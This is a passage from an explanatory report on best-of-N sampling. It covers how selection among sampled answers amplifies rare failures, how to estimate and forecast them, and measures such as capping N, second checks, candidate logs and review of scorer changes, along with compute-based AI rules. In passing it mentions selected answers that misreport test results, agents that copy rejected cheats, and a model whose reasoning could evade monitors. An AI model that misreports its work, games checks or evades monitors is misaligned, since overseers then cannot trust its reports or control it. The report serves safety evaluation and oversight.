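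Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this. They study correct answers rather than failures, but the mathematics is the same. They consider the average, over all prompts, of 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is a prompt's chance of producing a correct answer in one draw and k is the number of draws. With n samples per prompt, a developer can estimate this average directly for any k up to n. For larger k, even unlimited prompts generally don't determine it, because different distributions of p can produce exactly the same test results. Adding prompts makes the estimates more precise, but estimating the average for larger k generally requires more samples per prompt.

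The remaining uncertainty varies widely. Singh and Singh used published data with 10,000 answers to each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems to work out what an evaluation with 16 answers per problem could have established. The share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 draws was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and by a factor of more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 answers per problem, the uncertainty fell to about 3% in the two cases that used a set of competition mathematics problems.

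Developers can get a single forecast by assuming a shape for the distribution of p. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one approach, which fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success rates on different problems. Singh and Singh want developers to report any such forecast beside the full range that the data allow. In one of their comparisons, a forecast of this type understated the share of unsolved problems by a factor of at least 85.

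#### Estimating one prompt's failure rate

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior testers miss when they sample only one answer per request, as is usual. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and had an automated judge rate the answers. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, so the two models differed in their rare answers even though they had looked equally safe with one.

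Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. For example, if 20% of the copy's answers are harmful and their average weight is 0.0005, the original model's rate is 0.2 × 0.0005, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates about this low from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary draws would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

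The estimate applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which outside testers may not have, and a way to recognize the failure.

#### Forecasting the worst prompt

Deployment also brings far more prompts than a test, and some of them will have higher failure rates than any test prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast these higher rates in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability of the unwanted behavior on each test prompt, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the larger number of prompts in deployment.

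The trend is a straight line if we plot −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the logarithm of p shrinks toward zero by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

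When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000 samples, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend on the test set and assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so a developer who tests on ordinary questions and then releases a coding agent can't rely on them.

None of these methods was designed to predict how a particular scorer ranks the failures. A developer who has only an estimate of p can use N·p as the worst-case failure rate for best-of-N, but getting a tighter bound requires running the scorer.

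### Practical measures

The most direct measure is to test the whole system at the N it will use. In the example of the deleted tests, if the scorer ranked failures first, 10,000 best-of-64 replies would contain six or seven failures on average, with only a 0.2% chance of containing none. The developer would generate 640,000 answers but examine only the 10,000 that the scorer selected, which would include the failures. If the scorer ranked failures last, the test would correctly find none.

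Some published tests already account for repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports robustness to misuse for a budget of n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. For simulated cyberattacks, the GPT-5.5 report counts a scenario as solved if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. Both tests measure the worst case, as if a perfect scorer were selecting for the dangerous answer. They are useful for measuring misuse, but they don't show what the product's own scorer will select.

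A test at the deployed N covers only the prompts tested and the current combination of model, N and scorer. If the program draws more samples for difficult requests, the test has to do the same. If an agent selects an output at every step, developers need to test complete tasks, since the effects of selection can compound across steps.

#### Capping the number of samples

Best-of-N makes an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample. Whatever the scorer favors, a cap on N therefore limits the probability of every rare failure, including those nobody has thought of.

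A cap on N does little to prevent common failures. It also has to cover all the selection behind a reply, including selection at each step of a task and any earlier rounds of fine-tuning on selected answers. Choosing N for true quality, with the methods described earlier, is a separate problem, because the N that gives the best average answers may make a rare but serious harm too likely.

#### Checking the chosen answer

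A second score that isn't used for selection can catch answers that were chosen because of the first scorer's errors. If it detects 90% of failures and its errors are independent of the first scorer's, the outcome still depends heavily on what the program does after detecting a failure.

Suppose that a program draws 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are failures that the first scorer ranks above all the others, and that a second check passes each failure 10% of the time, independently. If the program checks only the top candidate and withholds it if it doesn't pass, a failure reaches the user 10% of the time. If the program instead moves down the list until a candidate passes, it is also selecting on the second score, and it returns a failure whenever at least one of the 20 passes, which happens 88% of the time. A safer fallback when the top candidate doesn't pass is to draw one new answer and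 check that. Only 2% of single draws are failures, so 0.2% would be failures that also pass.

Checking with a second, independent scorer misses the errors that both scorers share, as with the reward model ensembles discussed earlier. Developers face the same problem when they use a misalignment detector to choose among whole models and then need a second detector to tell whether the first is still informative.

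#### Keeping the rejected candidates

A log of all the candidates and their scores shows what the scorer chose between. Suppose a developer saves 64 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts and finds that 64 of the 64,000 candidates misreport a test result, a rate of 0.1%. If 50 of the 1,000 winners misreport one, the rate among winners is 5%. Selection has made this failure 50 times as common, out of a maximum of 64, so the scorer strongly favors it. If the rate among winners were also 0.1%, the problem would come from the model, and changing the scorer might not help much.

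A log of only the winners would show the 5% rate but not its cause. Saving everything takes storage and may raise privacy problems, although doing so for a random sample of prompts is often enough. The log reveals only failures that a person or classifier looks for. It also needs to be inaccessible to other agents, which might copy rejected cheats as they did in Vaid's experiments.

#### Reviewing changes to the scorer

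Replacing the scorer changes the induced policy on every prompt, even though the model's weights stay the same. If the old and new scorers ranked 64 candidates in unrelated orders, they would choose different winners on 98% of prompts. A change of that size deserves the same review as a new training run: a record of what changed and why, repeated safety tests, and a gradual release.

Developers can do part of this review with saved candidates. They can run the new scorer on them without generating new text, then have people read a sample of the cases where the winner changed. This shows how the new scorer ranks answers that have already come up, but it misses flaws that affect only rarer answers. It also doesn't help if an outside company updates the scoring model without announcing it. Developers can reduce that risk by using a fixed version of the scorer and logging it along with N and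 the version of the model that generates the candidates.

### Selection compared with retraining

In some ways selection is easier to oversee than retraining. Best-of-N generates every candidate in full, so a reviewer can compare the chosen answer with the rejected ones. After retraining, a reviewer can sample from the old and new models but has no record of why one particular answer replaced another. A developer who finds a flaw in the scorer can replace the scorer the same day, whereas a model trained on the flawed score may keep the behavior it learned.

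Selection is also quick to switch off, since setting N to 1 stops it from the next request on. This doesn't undo actions an agent has already taken, or remove the influence of selected answers that remain in its notes or in training data. Going back to an earlier model is often simple too if the developer has kept the weights, which makes this advantage over training smaller.

Overseers may also learn less from reading candidates than they once did. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. The reasoning in a rejected candidate is incomplete evidence of why the model wrote that answer.

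A change in N or the scorer can escape notice because it doesn't create a new model, so it doesn't trigger procedures that start when a developer finishes training or releases new weights. A developer can choose to test such a setting separately, as with GPT-5.5 Pro, but that depends on the developer judging that the setting matters.

Users can also select for themselves. Someone who asks the same question 20 times and keeps the most convenient answer is running best-of-20 with their own judgment as the scorer. The developer sees 20 ordinary requests and can't test that scorer or review changes to it. Capping N inside the product doesn't limit this, and with open weights the developer doesn't see the requests at all. For failures that a user might want, the relevant number is therefore the model's failure rate over many attempts, which Angell and colleagues measured.

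### Rules based on training compute

Some major AI laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26. Neither total includes the computation used to answer customers' queries once the model is finished.

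Under the EU AI Act, compute used for best-of-N can count toward the training total when the selected answers become training data for the next model, but may not count when they only go to users. One of the Act's recitals, which guide how the law is read, includes synthetic data generation before deployment in the total. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training, but its definition doesn't mention generated data.

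Best-of-N can use far more compute in deployment than in training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^15 operations to write a 10,000-token answer. Drawing 64 answers to each of a million training prompts takes about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of the EU threshold. Serving a billion requests with best-of-64 takes 1.3 × 10^26 operations, or 13 times the threshold, but none of these operations count toward it.

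The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a 2025 paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, that a rapid shift toward using compute at deployment would undermine rules based on training-compute thresholds. A model below the threshold could then have capabilities that regulators expected only above it. Ord thought the effects would be less clear if developers used the extra compute during training. They might range from a revival of earlier scaling trends to a form of self-improvement in which models repeatedly learn from their own amplified outputs. Repeatedly distilling best-of-N outputs back into the model is a simple version of that loop.

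Best-of-N alone can take a small model only so far, because the number of draws it needs grows exponentially. Regulators can therefore still use training compute as a rough guide to which models to examine. But it is a poor guide to how to examine them, because two systems with the same weights can perform as differently as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro did on biochemistry.

A rule could cover this without a new threshold by requiring developers to test each model at the largest N they offer, and to retest when they raise N or replace the scorer. SB 53 already requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It is debatable whether a larger N or a new scorer counts as a substantial modification, since the model itself hasn't changed.
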